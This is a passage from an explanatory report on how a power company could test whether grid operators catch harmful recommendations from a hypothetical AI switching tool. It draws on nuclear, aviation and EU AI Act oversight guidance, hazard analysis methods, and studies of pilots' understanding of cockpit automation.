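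A two-minute reserve needs a reason. One method the NRC accepts is to make the reserve as long as the slowest recovery from any single credible operator error. Suppose a grid operator who sends the command to the wrong breaker needs two minutes to notice and correct the mistake. The reserve just covers that. But the operator could just as credibly blame the evening peak, ask a power station to change its output, and wait four minutes before seeing that the flow is still climbing, which is twice as long as the reserve.

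An exercise in the NRC's fire guidance arrived at a larger margin. It suggested that crews should have twice the time they need in a demonstration, to allow for problems the demonstration leaves out, such as smoke, a locked door, a stiff handwheel, or an intermittent radio. The NRC included this as an illustration and does not require the factor of two. On the grid, where operators need 8 minutes and have 10, doubling would require either 16 available minutes or operators who need only 5.

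The NRC's reviewers also look more closely when the time available exceeds the time needed by less than 30 minutes, and they expect the applicant to have checked its early estimates by at least two methods. The grid operator has only 10 minutes in total, which is very tight by nuclear standards for an action assigned to a person. If crews can't manage such an action, the NRC advises changing the design and considering automating the action.

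### Why the average time misleads

Suppose the 24 operators who stopped the harmful action in time took 6.5 minutes on average, and the simulator kept running until the other six had also dealt with it, after 13 minutes each. The mean for all 30 is (24 × 6.5 + 6 × 13) / 30 = 7.8 minutes. This is within the planned 8 minutes, even though one operator in five was too late. In real use, the operators would be facing separate events, so a fast response to one would not make up for a late response to another.

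The average can look even better if the six never intervene, because the log then has no response times for them. An analyst who averages the logged times gets 6.5 minutes.

Adding up the slowest time for each stage can instead overestimate how long a slow operator takes. If one person took 6 minutes to notice, another took 7 to diagnose and a third took 2 to act, the sum is 15 minutes, but perhaps nobody took that long. The company should add up each operator's own times and look at the slowest totals.

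The NRC applies two checks to the times from a simulator. The crews' mean time must not exceed the analysis's estimate, and each crew's time plus the reserve must be shorter than the time available. The grid operators pass the first check because their mean was 7.8 minutes and the estimate was 8. To pass the second, every operator would have to finish in under 8 minutes, so the six who took 13 fail. An operator who took 9 minutes would also fail, despite preventing the harm, because they would have used time the company reserved for mishaps.

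### Setting the pass criteria before the trial

Almost any result can look acceptable after the test. A manager who hoped for a pass can describe 24 successes out of 30 as "a large majority", while one who distrusts the tool can call the same result a 20% failure rate. To guard against this, NUREG-0711 has applicants who submit a test plan for review specify the pass/fail measures for each scenario. The NRC will not accept a plan that leaves the details for later.

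NUREG-0711 separates measures that decide whether the design passes from diagnostic measures, which help to explain the result. For the power company, the pass criteria concern what happened to the grid and might be:

- in at least 27 of 30 attempts, the operator rejects the harmful recommendation or reverses it within 10 minutes, and the neighbouring line stays connected;
- in those attempts the operator's remedy does not overload another line;
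- operators accept at least 95% of the sound recommendations mixed in with the harmful one.

The last criterion catches people who protect the grid by rejecting everything. (How firmly 30 attempts can establish a 90% rate is a separate matter of sample size.)

Diagnostic measures would include when the operator first looked at the neighbouring line, what they thought was wrong, how heavy they found the workload, and whether they knew why the recommendation was harmful. Understanding should not be a condition of passing, because an operator who rejects the recommendation just because the flows "look odd" has still prevented the harm. A perfect explanation in the twelfth minute comes too late to prevent it and should not earn a pass.

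It should still examine those answers closely. If 27 operators succeed but 15 of them give a wrong reason, those 15 may have reacted to some quirk of the scenario and might not handle a slightly different failure.

The numbers in the criteria also need a basis, and NUREG-0711 lists four. A *requirement* comes from engineering analysis, as the 10 minutes do. A *benchmark* is the performance of one existing system that people already accept, a *norm* draws on many earlier systems, and the fourth basis is *expert judgement*. The power company could set its success rate by benchmark, measuring how often operators without the tool catch a colleague's bad switching plan. That would show whether operators do worse with the tool, but if they were already poor at catching bad plans, matching their old record would not make the grid safe.

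The plan should also state what happens after a failed trial. Under an NRC template for new control rooms, the criteria count as met if crews satisfy them on the first attempt or after the applicant has remedied the failures. That is reasonable when the remedy is real, such as a clearer display. Without one, repeating the trial can produce a pass by chance. If operators succeed 80% of the time, a group of 30 has about a 12% chance of 27 or more successes. A company that keeps testing new groups then has almost an even chance of a pass within five attempts.

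### What the authorities ask for

Regulators differ in how much of this they demand, and the nuclear approach is the most exacting of the three compared here. NUREG-0711 calls for "integrated system validation", in which licensed operators or their equivalents work through scenarios in a realistic simulator and the applicant judges the equipment, procedures and people together by the results. Those who run the validation must not have worked on the design. If performance misses a pass criterion, the applicant has to resolve the problem before the design is accepted. Applicants should also allow for performance varying more in real work than in the test, and record how the test differed from real work. One difference the NRC mentions is that the test involves no conflict between safety and production, which would matter for grid operators under pressure to keep power cheap. NUREG-0711 is guidance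 for the NRC's own reviewers, not binding law.

In aviation, the manufacturer's safety analysis may take credit for what pilots will do, and the authority asks for reasons to believe it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is voluntary guidance that replaced a version from 1988. Where the analysis relies on the crew, it asks the manufacturer to verify that:

- the aircraft actually gives the indication that the crew is supposed to respond to;
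- the crew will recognise it;
- the crew can reasonably be expected to complete the action successfully and in time.

The manufacturer does this by consulting engineers, pilots and human-factors specialists. In complex situations their conclusions "may need to be confirmed" in a simulator or in flight, so a trial is not always required. The manufacturer should also examine what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and justify its assumptions. If it cannot validate an important assumption, it has to build in extra caution or show that the conclusion would hold anyway.

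None of this includes a success rate, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew error. That view is defensible given the evidence, but it means that once specialists judge that the crew will recognise the indication and that the workload is not excessive, analysts may treat the action as satisfactorily done. In the grid's notation, they set p to 1 although its value is unknown. Boeing's assumptions about 737 MAX pilots went wrong at this step, and the 2024 guidance relies on specialists to be more sceptical in future.

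Such an analysis can also use a number that nobody has measured. GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), by a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, describes how this happened with pilot response times. FAA guidance for test flights tells pilots to wait about one second to represent recognising a malfunction, then another one to three seconds to represent reacting. An international review after the MAX crashes observed that manufacturers seemed to have turned this into a design assumption that airline pilots will respond correctly within four seconds. But test pilots know which malfunction is coming and what to do about it. The reviewers found no studies that supported the figures. They did find FAA studies in which private and other general-aviation pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to respond, and a NASA study in which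 airline pilots were much slower than the guidance suggests, even when they expected the event.

The power company would repeat the mistake if it took its "3 minutes to notice" from the engineers who designed the scenario. A 2020 US law, quoted in the GAMA report, is meant to prevent this for airliners. Once the FAA has issued the accompanying regulations, it may certify a new design only if the manufacturer has used realistic response times based on test data, analysis or another technical validation method.

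Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers far more kinds of system but is far less specific. It requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) summarises the article as saying that overseers should understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its outputs correctly, and be able to disregard, override or stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 14 sets no time limit or success rate, which is understandable because the law applies to uses as different as exam marking and power grids.

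It also divides the work, with the provider building some oversight measures into the system and identifying others for the organisation that uses it. For the grid tool, the supplier and the power company would have to write the full claim together, because the supplier knows more about how the model might fail and the power company knows how fast its lines heat up and who works nights.

These duties do not yet apply to most of the systems they were written for. The European Parliament adopted amendments in June 2026, and the resulting Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the main deadline for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the oversight obligations are unchanged for the Annex III uses, which include safety components in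 electricity supply and so may include the grid tool. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendments are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has mainly gained time for itself.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. In 2025 Langer and colleagues reported that the European bodies CEN and CENELEC and the international bodies ISO and IEC were still drafting theirs. They warn that until there are standards concrete enough to test against, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could defend whatever it had done as the best possible option.

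### Checklists or trials

An auditor could check compliance with Article 14 with a checklist. Langer and colleagues offer sample items: someone has told the overseer about the tendency to over-trust AI outputs, the overseer has had adequate training, and there is a stop button. A checklist is quick to use and needs no simulator. A small firm can use one, and different auditors should reach much the same answers.

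The power company could tick all three items and still have six operators in 30 who let the line overload. The items cover only what the organisation has provided, and an operator who has attended a talk on automation bias may be just as biased afterwards. Lengthening the list has limited value because, as Langer and colleagues point out, one could keep adding finer requirements, such as the overseer's skills or the longest permissible shift.

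The alternative is to have overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly. This measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it takes money and people who know how to run such studies. Results from one setting may not hold in another. A driver supervising an automated car has to stay vigilant for hours, whereas someone reviewing credit decisions may mostly need training in ethical reasoning. It is also unclear how often to repeat the study as the software and staff change.

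Some failures are hard to stage because people disagree about what counts as a failure. The grid operator's error is obvious once the line disconnects. In hiring, a trial would need applicants whom the software has treated unfairly, but fairness has several definitions, and no decision can satisfy them all. The claim about the operator can still take the same form, with a time limit that ends when the rejection letter goes out, but the organisation must first choose a definition of fairness.

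Langer and colleagues argue for combining the two methods. They suggest starting with the checklist and adding an empirical test where the checklist result isn't clear enough, and they see finding a workable combination as a task for the near future. Starting with the checklist would keep costs down, since most systems would never need a trial.

The weak point is the rule for when to order a test, because a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. An auditor who asked the *Royal Majesty*'s officers what "DR" meant would have heard the right answer and had no reason to order a test. It would be safer to base the decision on the stakes and the time available, much as the NRC looks harder at any action with less than 30 minutes to spare. An action that must succeed within 10 minutes to prevent a blackout would then require a test even if the checklist showed no problem.

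The checklist would still come first, because the company can learn from a failed item even when a pass is uninformative. For example, it can find out in an afternoon that an operator's account lacks permission to override the tool, without paying 30 people to take part in a simulator test.

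## Finding failures to test when none has been recorded

The power company's claim covers one kind of failure, a recommendation to open a line whose loss would overload its neighbour. The tool could fail in other ways, and because no incidents have been recorded, the company has to work out what they are. Engineers face the same problem with aircraft and power stations that nobody has built. They use hazard analysis, which starts from a description of the system and derives the ways it could cause harm. For a learned model, the company also needs to search for situations in which the model goes wrong.

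### Analysing the system on paper

Functional hazard assessment starts from what a system is for rather than how it works. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) outlines the aviation version. Analysts list the system's functions and ask how each could fail in each phase of flight. They judge how each failure would affect the aircraft, the people on board and the crew, and base the severity rating on the phase with the worst outcome.

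The grid tool's function is to recommend switching actions that keep every line within its limit. It could recommend a harmful action, recommend nothing when action is needed, recommend the right action too late, or stop working. Instead of phases of flight, the company can use operating conditions such as a quiet night, the evening peak, or a storm with one line already out. A missing recommendation does no harm on a quiet night, when no line is near its limit. During the storm it could let an overload spread across the region, so the company rates this failure by its effect in the storm. This method produces a short list of failures but not their causes, which testers need in order to work out what else would appear on the operator's screens.

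In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts take each part of a system in turn, ask how it could fail, and trace the effects on the whole system. For example, a flow meter could stick at an old reading, the data link could lag by five minutes, or the table of line limits could still hold winter values in July. Lines can safely carry less in summer because the air cools them less, so the tool would count on spare capacity that doesn't exist.

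Analysts commonly score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. When no failure has been recorded, they have no good basis for the likelihood score. If a disastrous, nearly undetectable failure scores 10 for severity and 9 for difficulty of detection, but someone guesses 1 for likelihood, the product is only 90. A middling failure that scores 5 on everything gets 125 and ranks above it. Leaving likelihood out is safer when deciding what to test.

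Trail of Bits' *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* goes further and calls FMEA unsuitable for AI-based systems, because it assumes that failures are random, as in hardware, and so does not uncover the design problems that cause systematic failures. This objection is fair for the model itself, which doesn't wear out and will usually repeat a bad recommendation in the same situation. But the tool also depends on meters, data links and servers that do break, and FMEA suits those well. It usually considers one fault at a time, though, so it can miss harm that requires two faults.

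System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. It can find accidents in which no part breaks. Applied to the grid, its four steps are:

1. *State the losses and hazards.* The losses include blackouts, damaged equipment and injured line workers. The main hazard is a line carrying more than its limit for longer than it can stand.
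2. *Draw the control structure.* The tool advises the operator, the operator commands the breakers, the breakers change the flows, and the meters report the flows to both the tool and the operator.
3. *Find the unsafe commands.* A command can cause harm if nobody gives it, if someone gives it in the wrong situation, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long.
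4. *Write the scenarios.* For each unsafe command, the analysts work out why a competent operator, or the tool, might give it.

Suppose the tool recommends closing line A and then opening line B. Both actions are sound, but the screen lists the newest recommendation first, so the operator opens B before closing A. For a few minutes the neighbouring line has to carry B's flow. An FMEA could easily miss this because no part has failed. In the fourth step, analysts have to guess what the operator believes. Formal methods that compare a model of the system with a model of those beliefs can make this more systematic.

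*From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA to AI systems, on the grounds that researchers have made little effort to formalise hazard analysis for whole systems. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* applies a system-theoretic analysis to doctors who receive diagnostic advice from software. It observes that evidence about the AI function alone, such as its robustness, does not fully cover how the software and the clinician interact. The same limit applies to evidence about the grid tool alone, since its recommendations in the last example were correct.

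### Where a learned model is likely to be wrong

Hazard analysis can list "the tool recommends a harmful action" as a hazard, but it can't identify the situations in which this particular model would do so. To find them, the company has to run the model on many situations and check its answers. The answers are easier to check at a power company than at a hospital. Engineers can calculate the power flows that would follow any switching action and see whether a line overloads, whereas a hospital may need an expert or a later biopsy to establish what was on a scan.

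Suppose the engineers generate 50,000 grid situations, deliberately including many unusual ones, and the tool's recommendation would overload a line in 100 of them. The average error rate is 0.2%. But 40 of the 100 errors fall among just 1,000 situations in which solar output is high and one line is out for maintenance, so the error rate there is 4%. Researchers call such a subgroup an error slice. *GH-ESD* (2025) gives the usual definition, in which S is an error slice if

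average error in S − average error overall > τ,

where τ is a threshold chosen beforehand. With τ at one percentage point, this subgroup qualifies easily, since the difference is 3.8 points. The 0.2% says little about how often the tool will fail in service, because the engineers chose the mix of situations.

Somebody still has to think of looking at solar output and maintenance together, though recent methods partly automate this. *AIA²* (2026) groups cases using both a numerical description of the input and the model's prediction, because using the input alone ignores how the model behaves and using the prediction alone mixes unrelated cases. *GH-ESD* starts from a hypothesis about what causes errors in image tasks and tests whether errors become more common as cases fit it better. For the grid, a steady rise in errors with solar output would be more convincing than one bad cluster, which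 could be due to chance.

*CB-SLICE* (2026) uses models that first predict concepts people can understand and then base their answers on them. Systematic errors must then originate in the concept predictions. If the grid tool worked this way, engineers might discover that it often misjudges whether the neighbouring line has spare capacity, and they would then also know what the operator needs to check. Most models aren't built like this, so people have to inspect the errors themselves. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) reduced that work by having software choose which errors a person should examine. On several slices of a toxic-comment detection task, the best methods achieved competitive accuracy using 2–10% of the available labels showing which cases belonged to the slice.

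All these methods find patterns in the cases they are given, but the engineers also need situations unlike the training data. *AI Hazard Management* (2023), which uses a power-grid application as its example, lists first the hazard of inadequately describing the intended operating environment. Without a good description, engineers can't properly test what the model has learned or recognise inputs from outside its range. Checking each measurement against its past range can miss new combinations of ordinary values. A grid with 40 lines has 780 possible pairs of lines out of service, and a few years of training data may include only a handful of them.

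Corrupted and delayed inputs are easier to produce. Engineers can start with a situation that the tool handles well, then freeze one meter, shift its reading by 10%, or delay all the data by five minutes, and check whether the recommendation becomes harmful. They should try many faults of each kind because, without a written rule to consult, they can't tell in advance which meter matters most. Gaube and colleagues also mention deliberate attacks, which can be hard to detect.

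A more direct approach is to search for confident errors. A search program varies the demand at each town, the solar output and the lines in service. It considers only situations in which the tool's recommendation would overload a line, and keeps the changes that raise the tool's confidence. The engineers have to restrict the search to physically possible conditions, or it will return impossible ones, such as a solar farm at full output at midnight. A realistic result shows only that the failure can happen, and it may be very rare. The failure is still worth testing, because an operator who relies on the confidence score will get no help from the score in spotting the error.

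Retraining introduces new failures. Suppose the old model made 40 harmful recommendations on a fixed set of situations and the new model makes 30. The new model is better on average, but if 12 of its 30 errors are in situations the old model handled correctly, operators will encounter them where they have learned from experience to trust the tool. Engineers can find these errors by running both models on the same situations and examining every case where their recommendations differ.

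Missy Cummings's 2024 taxonomy for AI hazard analysis helps to explain how such errors reach an operator. It builds on the "Swiss cheese" model, which treats each safeguard as a slice with holes and an accident as the result of holes lining up. The layers in her taxonomy are oversight, design, maintenance and testing. On the grid, the designers might train the model without any cases of two lines being out, and the testers might use data from the same years, with the same gap. A new solar farm then makes the missing situation more common, but nobody updates the model, and no manager is responsible for checking whether the tool is still fit for use. By working through the layers, the company can construct a plausible history for a failure and identify the conditions to reproduce in a test.

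At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Cummings called maintenance a major risk that people often overlook. She also warned against assuming that a system built for one setting will work in another, citing Cruise, whose self-driving cars had expanded into San Francisco without enough training on articulated buses. The power company can use incidents like this even though its own log is empty. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* uses reports from the public AI Incident Database to identify six ways in which AI causes harm, including failure of human oversight.

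### What faulty instruments do to operators

Nuclear engineers have studied control-room instrument failures for decades. The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, published in 2025, draws on experiments, plant experience and records of digital failures. It connects the instruments and controls, the displays, and the operator's performance, which engineers often analyse separately. One chapter identifies the displays that operators use with the digital system that controls the water supply to a steam generator, and examines how degraded conditions of a valve controller would affect those displays.

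The power company can trace a meter fault in the same way. Suppose the meter on the neighbouring line sticks at a low reading, and the tool then recommends a switching action that would overload that line. The operator's display uses the same meter, so the flow appears normal before and after the action, and operators never see the rise they are supposed to notice. A trial in which the display shows the true flow would therefore be much too easy.

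Some evidence of a failure usually remains in other readings. If gauges show more water entering a tank than leaving it while the level stays constant, at least one gauge is wrong or the tank is leaking. The power entering a substation also has to match the power leaving it, including what local customers use. If a meter sticks, the figures stop adding up, but the operator will notice only if the display makes the comparison easy or they have a reason to do the sum.

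An operator who does notice still has to decide whether the grid has changed or the instrument is faulty. Partial faults are especially useful in a trial because a reading that is 10% low could easily be true, unlike a blank reading, which is obviously a fault.

### Mistakes the operator could add

In GAMA's predictive error analysis, analysts start by breaking the crew's work into tasks and comparing each with a list of error types. The example list has eleven: failing to do the task; doing it incompletely, in the wrong direction, too early, too late, too much or too little; repeating it; doing the wrong task; using the wrong control; and misreading information. Analysts can include an error that no crew has reported, since it may have happened without being properly recorded.

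Several of these types apply to the grid operator who has to reverse a harmful action. The operator might close the breaker at one end of the line and forget the other, send the command to a similarly named line, or misread the flow. Each mistake could make the intervention fail even when the diagnosis is correct, so the simulator has to let operators make these mistakes and show the consequences. If an instructor carries out the operator's spoken orders, the trial will miss them.

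Analysts describe each error first without safeguards and then with them. If the safeguards reduce the outcome from catastrophic to major, they need close scrutiny because the safety argument depends on them. GAMA lets only some safeguards lower the severity. A confirmation box reading "Open line 14?" makes the error less likely, but the harm is just as bad if the operator clicks "yes" out of habit. An interlock that blocks the command does reduce the harm. Like the FAA, GAMA does not assign probabilities to crew errors, although specialists in human reliability analysis do try to estimate them.

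GAMA argues that this desk work can be more comprehensive than a test, because rare errors may never appear in a handful of trials and setting up a test of one particular error can alert the participants to it. But GAMA recommends considering a single crew error at a time, and its method assumes that everything is normal when the crew enters the aircraft unless the analysts specify otherwise. The power company should specify abnormal starting conditions for at least some cases, because an operator may start a shift after the previous operator has accepted a harmful recommendation, much as an officer may take over the watch on a ship that is already off course.

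### Choosing which failures to stage

The company may now have a hundred candidate failures and time to stage only a few. It can first rule out those that would cause little harm. Failures that would leave the operator only a few seconds to respond don't need a trial either, because nobody could stop them reliably and the company has to change the design. Among the rest, those least visible to the operator deserve priority, particularly when there would be little time to respond.

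One trial can cover several candidate failures if they would look identical to the operator. Boeing's simulator trials for the 737 MAX relied on the same idea but left out the alarms, so testers should combine two failures only after listing every alarm, reading and message that each would produce.

The following four candidates are invented, like the tool itself.

| Failure | Harm if nobody intervenes | Time budget | Cues for the operator |
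|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice: the model misjudges an unusual pattern of flows and recommends opening the wrong line | Neighbouring line disconnects; failure may spread | 10 minutes | Neighbouring line's flow climbs, as it often does at the evening peak; no alarm |
| Wrong advice caused by a stuck meter | The same | 10 minutes | Neighbouring line's flow looks normal; substation figures don't add up; maintenance screen may show a meter warning |
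| Missing advice: a line nears its limit and the tool recommends nothing | That line disconnects | 20 minutes | Flow climbs; list of recommendations is empty, as on a quiet day |
| Breakdown: the tool stops and displays an error | Overloads build up if the operator can't manage without it | 40 minutes | Error message and alarm tone |

The two kinds of wrong advice can both lead to commission errors, but operators need different checks to catch them. An operator who watches the neighbouring line closely could catch the model's misjudgement but be falsely reassured by the stuck meter. Missing advice tests for omission errors. The breakdown is the easiest failure to notice, but it is worth testing because the operator then has to run the grid unaided, perhaps after months of only approving the tool's suggestions.

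Testers who don't choose failures deliberately may end up using whichever are easiest to stage. Kanaan and Donmez (2024) reviewed 164 studies of vehicle automation and found only two that used what they classed as systemic failures. These include automation running outside the conditions it was designed for and automation that continues despite an undetected fault. Many of the studies used similar takeover scenarios. The grid tool's wrong advice and missing advice resemble systemic failures, so a company that copied its scenarios from published experiments could easily leave them out.

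### The failure nobody imagined

The worst failure may be one that nobody thought of, and no list can rule this out. Such a failure would add its own term, f(1 − p), to the expected number of failures that get past the operator, and the company would know neither f nor p. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) calls listing all the harms an AI system could cause intractable, and *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* accepts that new accidents may reveal weaknesses missing from its taxonomy. Cummings warns in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that AI failure modes are hard to predict.

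For the grid, the objection is weaker than it appears, because whatever goes wrong inside the tool, the damage comes from a line being open or closed when it shouldn't be. An operator who reliably spots a developing overload can stop many failures without knowing their cause. But the cause still affects which cues the operator sees, as with the stuck meter, so practice with one cause doesn't guarantee success with another.

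The company can roughly estimate how many failures it has missed by having two teams list them independently. Suppose one team lists 20 failures and the other lists 15, with 12 on both lists. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from this kind of overlap, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish appear in a second. The same calculation gives 20 × 15 / 12 = 25 failures in total. The teams have found 23 between them, so about two remain.

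This estimate assumes that a failure found by one team is no more likely to be found by the other. But some failures are easier to think of, and engineers with the same training tend to think of the same ones. If all 15 failures on the second list were also on the first, the formula would give a total of 20, suggesting that nothing was missing, even though both teams might have missed the same failures. The figure is best read as a rough minimum. Under GAMA, different teams should reach similar results, which is sensible for checking that a method is repeatable, but the power company gains more from teams with different backgrounds. One could consist of the supplier's engineers and the other of night-shift operators and people from another grid company.

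Varying the scenarios helps show whether operators have only learned to recognise particular test failures. The company can have one team design failures for training and another design failures that neither the trainers nor the operators see before the trial. If operators stop 90% of the familiar failures but only 60% of the new ones, 60% is the better estimate of how often they would stop a failure nobody has imagined. That estimate could still be too high, because testers can stage only failures that someone has imagined and the simulator can reproduce.

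Testers can use deliberately ambiguous cases to see what operators do before they know what is wrong. For example, during the first four minutes, either the evening peak or a bad switching action could explain a rising power flow. A good operator might compare the substation's figures, phone a colleague in the field, or choose an action that is easy to reverse. In some of the ambiguous cases, the system's recommendation should look odd but be sound. Before the test, the testers should ask several experienced operators to work through each case separately and then agree on which responses are acceptable.

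An operator who handles these cases well probably has habits that would help with an unfamiliar failure, as long as the failure leaves some trace on the displays. If the company finds a harmful failure in its analysis that leaves no trace, testing operators on it is pointless until engineers add an instrument that reveals it.

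## Testing whether operators understand how the system behaves

An operator can stop a harmful recommendation without understanding the tool. Someone who turns down one recommendation in five, more or less at random, has a 20% chance of turning down the harmful one in a trial, and if they do, the log will show a success. So the power company should test understanding separately.

Understanding also matters because operators recognise many faults by noticing unusual behaviour. An operator who can't say what the tool normally recommends when solar output drops has no baseline for spotting an odd recommendation. An operator with a poor mental model of the tool, the psychologists' term for a working idea of how something behaves, may still protect the grid by checking the line flows. A low score on an understanding test therefore doesn't prove that p is low, but it does suggest that the operator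 depends heavily on that one check, which would fail if a meter were stuck.

An operator can also answer 40 questions in about an hour, whereas a simulator session of the same length may have room for only one or two staged failures.

### Predicting the next recommendation

The simplest test is to show operators a grid situation, hide the tool's answer, and ask what it will be. An item might read:

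*It is 17:30. Line 14 is carrying 92% of its limit and the flow is rising. Line 9 is out for maintenance. What will the tool put at the top of its list: open line 12, close line 7, open line 15, or no action?*

The company can take situations from its own logs and get the correct answers by running the tool on them. But a test that uses only ordinary situations will mostly measure how well people know the grid. Suppose the test has 40 items, and in 10 of them the tool makes a harmful recommendation that the engineers found while searching for errors. An operator who assumes that the tool always does what a good engineer would do could get the other 30 right and score 75%, while missing all 10 harmful recommendations. Another operator might also score 75% by predicting 23 of the sound recommendations and 7 of the harmful ones, and would know much more about how the tool fails.

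Each item should also ask what the tool *ought* to recommend, to separate knowledge of the tool from knowledge of the grid. An operator who correctly predicts that the tool will recommend something other than what it should has spotted a weakness in the tool. If the operator gives the same harmful action for both answers, they need training on the grid itself.

Nobody will predict a learned model perfectly, and operators don't need to. It may be enough to predict the kind of action, such as relieving line 14 by opening something to its north. The company has to rerun the tool on the test items after each retraining, because the correct predictions may have changed.

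### Saying where the tool is likely to be wrong

Operators can also be useful without predicting the exact error if they know when to check more carefully. In their error search, the engineers found that the tool was wrong unusually often when solar output was high and one line was out for maintenance. Testers could show operators two situations side by side, one from that group and one from outside it, and ask which is more likely to lead to a harmful recommendation from the tool. With 20 such pairs, someone who guesses gets 10 right on average and has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more.

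Other items can ask about causes:

*The flow meter on line 14 has frozen at an old reading. Which of the tool's recommendations would you still accept without a further check, and what would you check for the rest?*

Open questions like this take longer to mark, but they can reveal beliefs that the testers didn't think to list. For example, an operator may answer that the tool would detect the frozen meter and ignore its readings. Operators may also name weaknesses that the engineers haven't found. If three people on the night shift say the tool does badly just after a storm, the engineers should test it on post-storm situations before marking the answer wrong.

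### Asking questions while the simulation is paused

Both of those tests can take place at a desk, where the operator has nothing else to do. In the control room, the same person also has to keep track of the grid. Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, tests this. The testers freeze a simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blank the screens, and ask about the situation. They then compare the answers with the simulator's own record. For the grid, the questions might be:

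- *What percentage of its limit is line 14 carrying?*
- *Why has that percentage risen in the past five minutes?*
- *If nobody acts, which line will reach its limit first, and how soon?*
- *What will the tool recommend next?*

The questions test whether an operator noticed a value, understood it and can predict what will follow, so wrong answers can show whether the operator failed to notice a problem or failed to diagnose it. Eye tracking could confirm that the operator looked at a line, but not how they interpreted it.

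Blanking the screens turns the exercise partly into a memory test. An experienced operator who knows exactly where to find the reading for line 14 may not remember that it is at 92%. This problem affects questions about what will happen next less than questions about single readings. Pausing to ask questions can also show operators where to look, since an operator who has just answered a question about line 14 will probably watch it when the simulation resumes. The company should therefore ask about several lines, and should not use the same run to measure how often operators stop a failure.

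Testers can also ask questions during quiet periods without stopping the simulation. This disturbs the work less, but the displays stay in view, so the operator can look up the answer.

### What airline pilots did not know about their automation

Questions of this kind exposed large gaps in professional pilots' understanding in the early 1990s. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, which can follow a programmed route and control climbs and descents. The system has many modes and sometimes switches between them without a command from the pilot.

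They began by surveying 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they didn't understand. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so these percentages could be too high for the airline as a whole.

The descriptions they collected are more useful than the percentages. In one, air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had not changed the cruising altitude in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have started down, it stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. The pilots were past that point by the time they worked out why. They started the descent themselves, and the computer then flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the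 planned path. In another 28 reports, pilots were surprised by a mode change they had not commanded.

Sarter and Woods also watched 10 crews train for the aircraft. The crews learned the routine procedures quickly. But a pilot who could describe what the automatic throttle did in a normal take-off might be unable to use that knowledge when asked about an aborted one. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, which a person can recite but not apply when it is needed.

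The researchers based an experiment on these findings. Twenty pilots each flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen had experience with the aircraft, and six were about to finish part of their training for it. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer introduced failures and recorded what the pilot did. The researchers asked the pilots most of their questions during quiet phases of the flight, without stopping it.

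| Task or question | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Routine tasks, such as changing the route | Fewer than 6 had difficulty with any of them |
| How would you abort the take-off at 40 knots? | 4 included disconnecting the automatic throttle |
| Which throttle modes will the display show during take-off? | 5 named both of the main ones |
| At what height does the mode for abandoning a landing become available? | 5 knew |
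| How would you leave approach mode once the aircraft is following the landing beams? | 3 knew all three ways; 7 knew none |

The aborted take-off shows why such gaps matter. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the throttle levers forward again if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it. Sixteen pilots said they would pull the levers back, reverse the thrust and brake, but didn't mention disconnecting the automatic throttle. When the researchers asked about that step, three of them realised they had missed it. Two others weren't sure, and suggested holding the levers back by hand. Of the four pilots who gave the right answer at once, one thought disconnecting was just standard procedure and didn't know what would happen without it. A trial that recorded only actions would not have distinguished that pilot from the three who understood.

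The pilots also had trouble noticing when something disappeared from the display. Late in the flight, the observer switched off the radio signal that guides the descent, and the matching indicator vanished. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display. The power company's operators might be just as slow to notice that the tool has stopped making recommendations.

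Experience helped with some items, but experienced pilots had gaps too. All six trainees failed to predict what the system would do if they demanded too steep a climb, compared with five of the 14 experienced pilots. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots may never discover such gaps because they can work around them by sticking to a few familiar methods. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

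That remark is a good argument against asking operators to rate their own understanding. Sarter and Woods found more problems in the simulator than the surveys had led them to expect, and more serious ones, but they treat this as only some indication that pilots are overconfident.

The experiment can't show how much pilots knew in general, since the researchers chose topics that had caused trouble before. It also recorded only what pilots said they would do in an aborted take-off. In a real one, a pilot who felt the levers creeping forward might well have held them back. For the power company, the method is more useful than the percentages. The researchers collected examples of what had surprised people who used the system, turned them into questions, and asked those questions during a realistic task. The company could do the same in a few weeks by asking its operators which recommendations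 have puzzled them.

### Knowing about a limitation without expecting it

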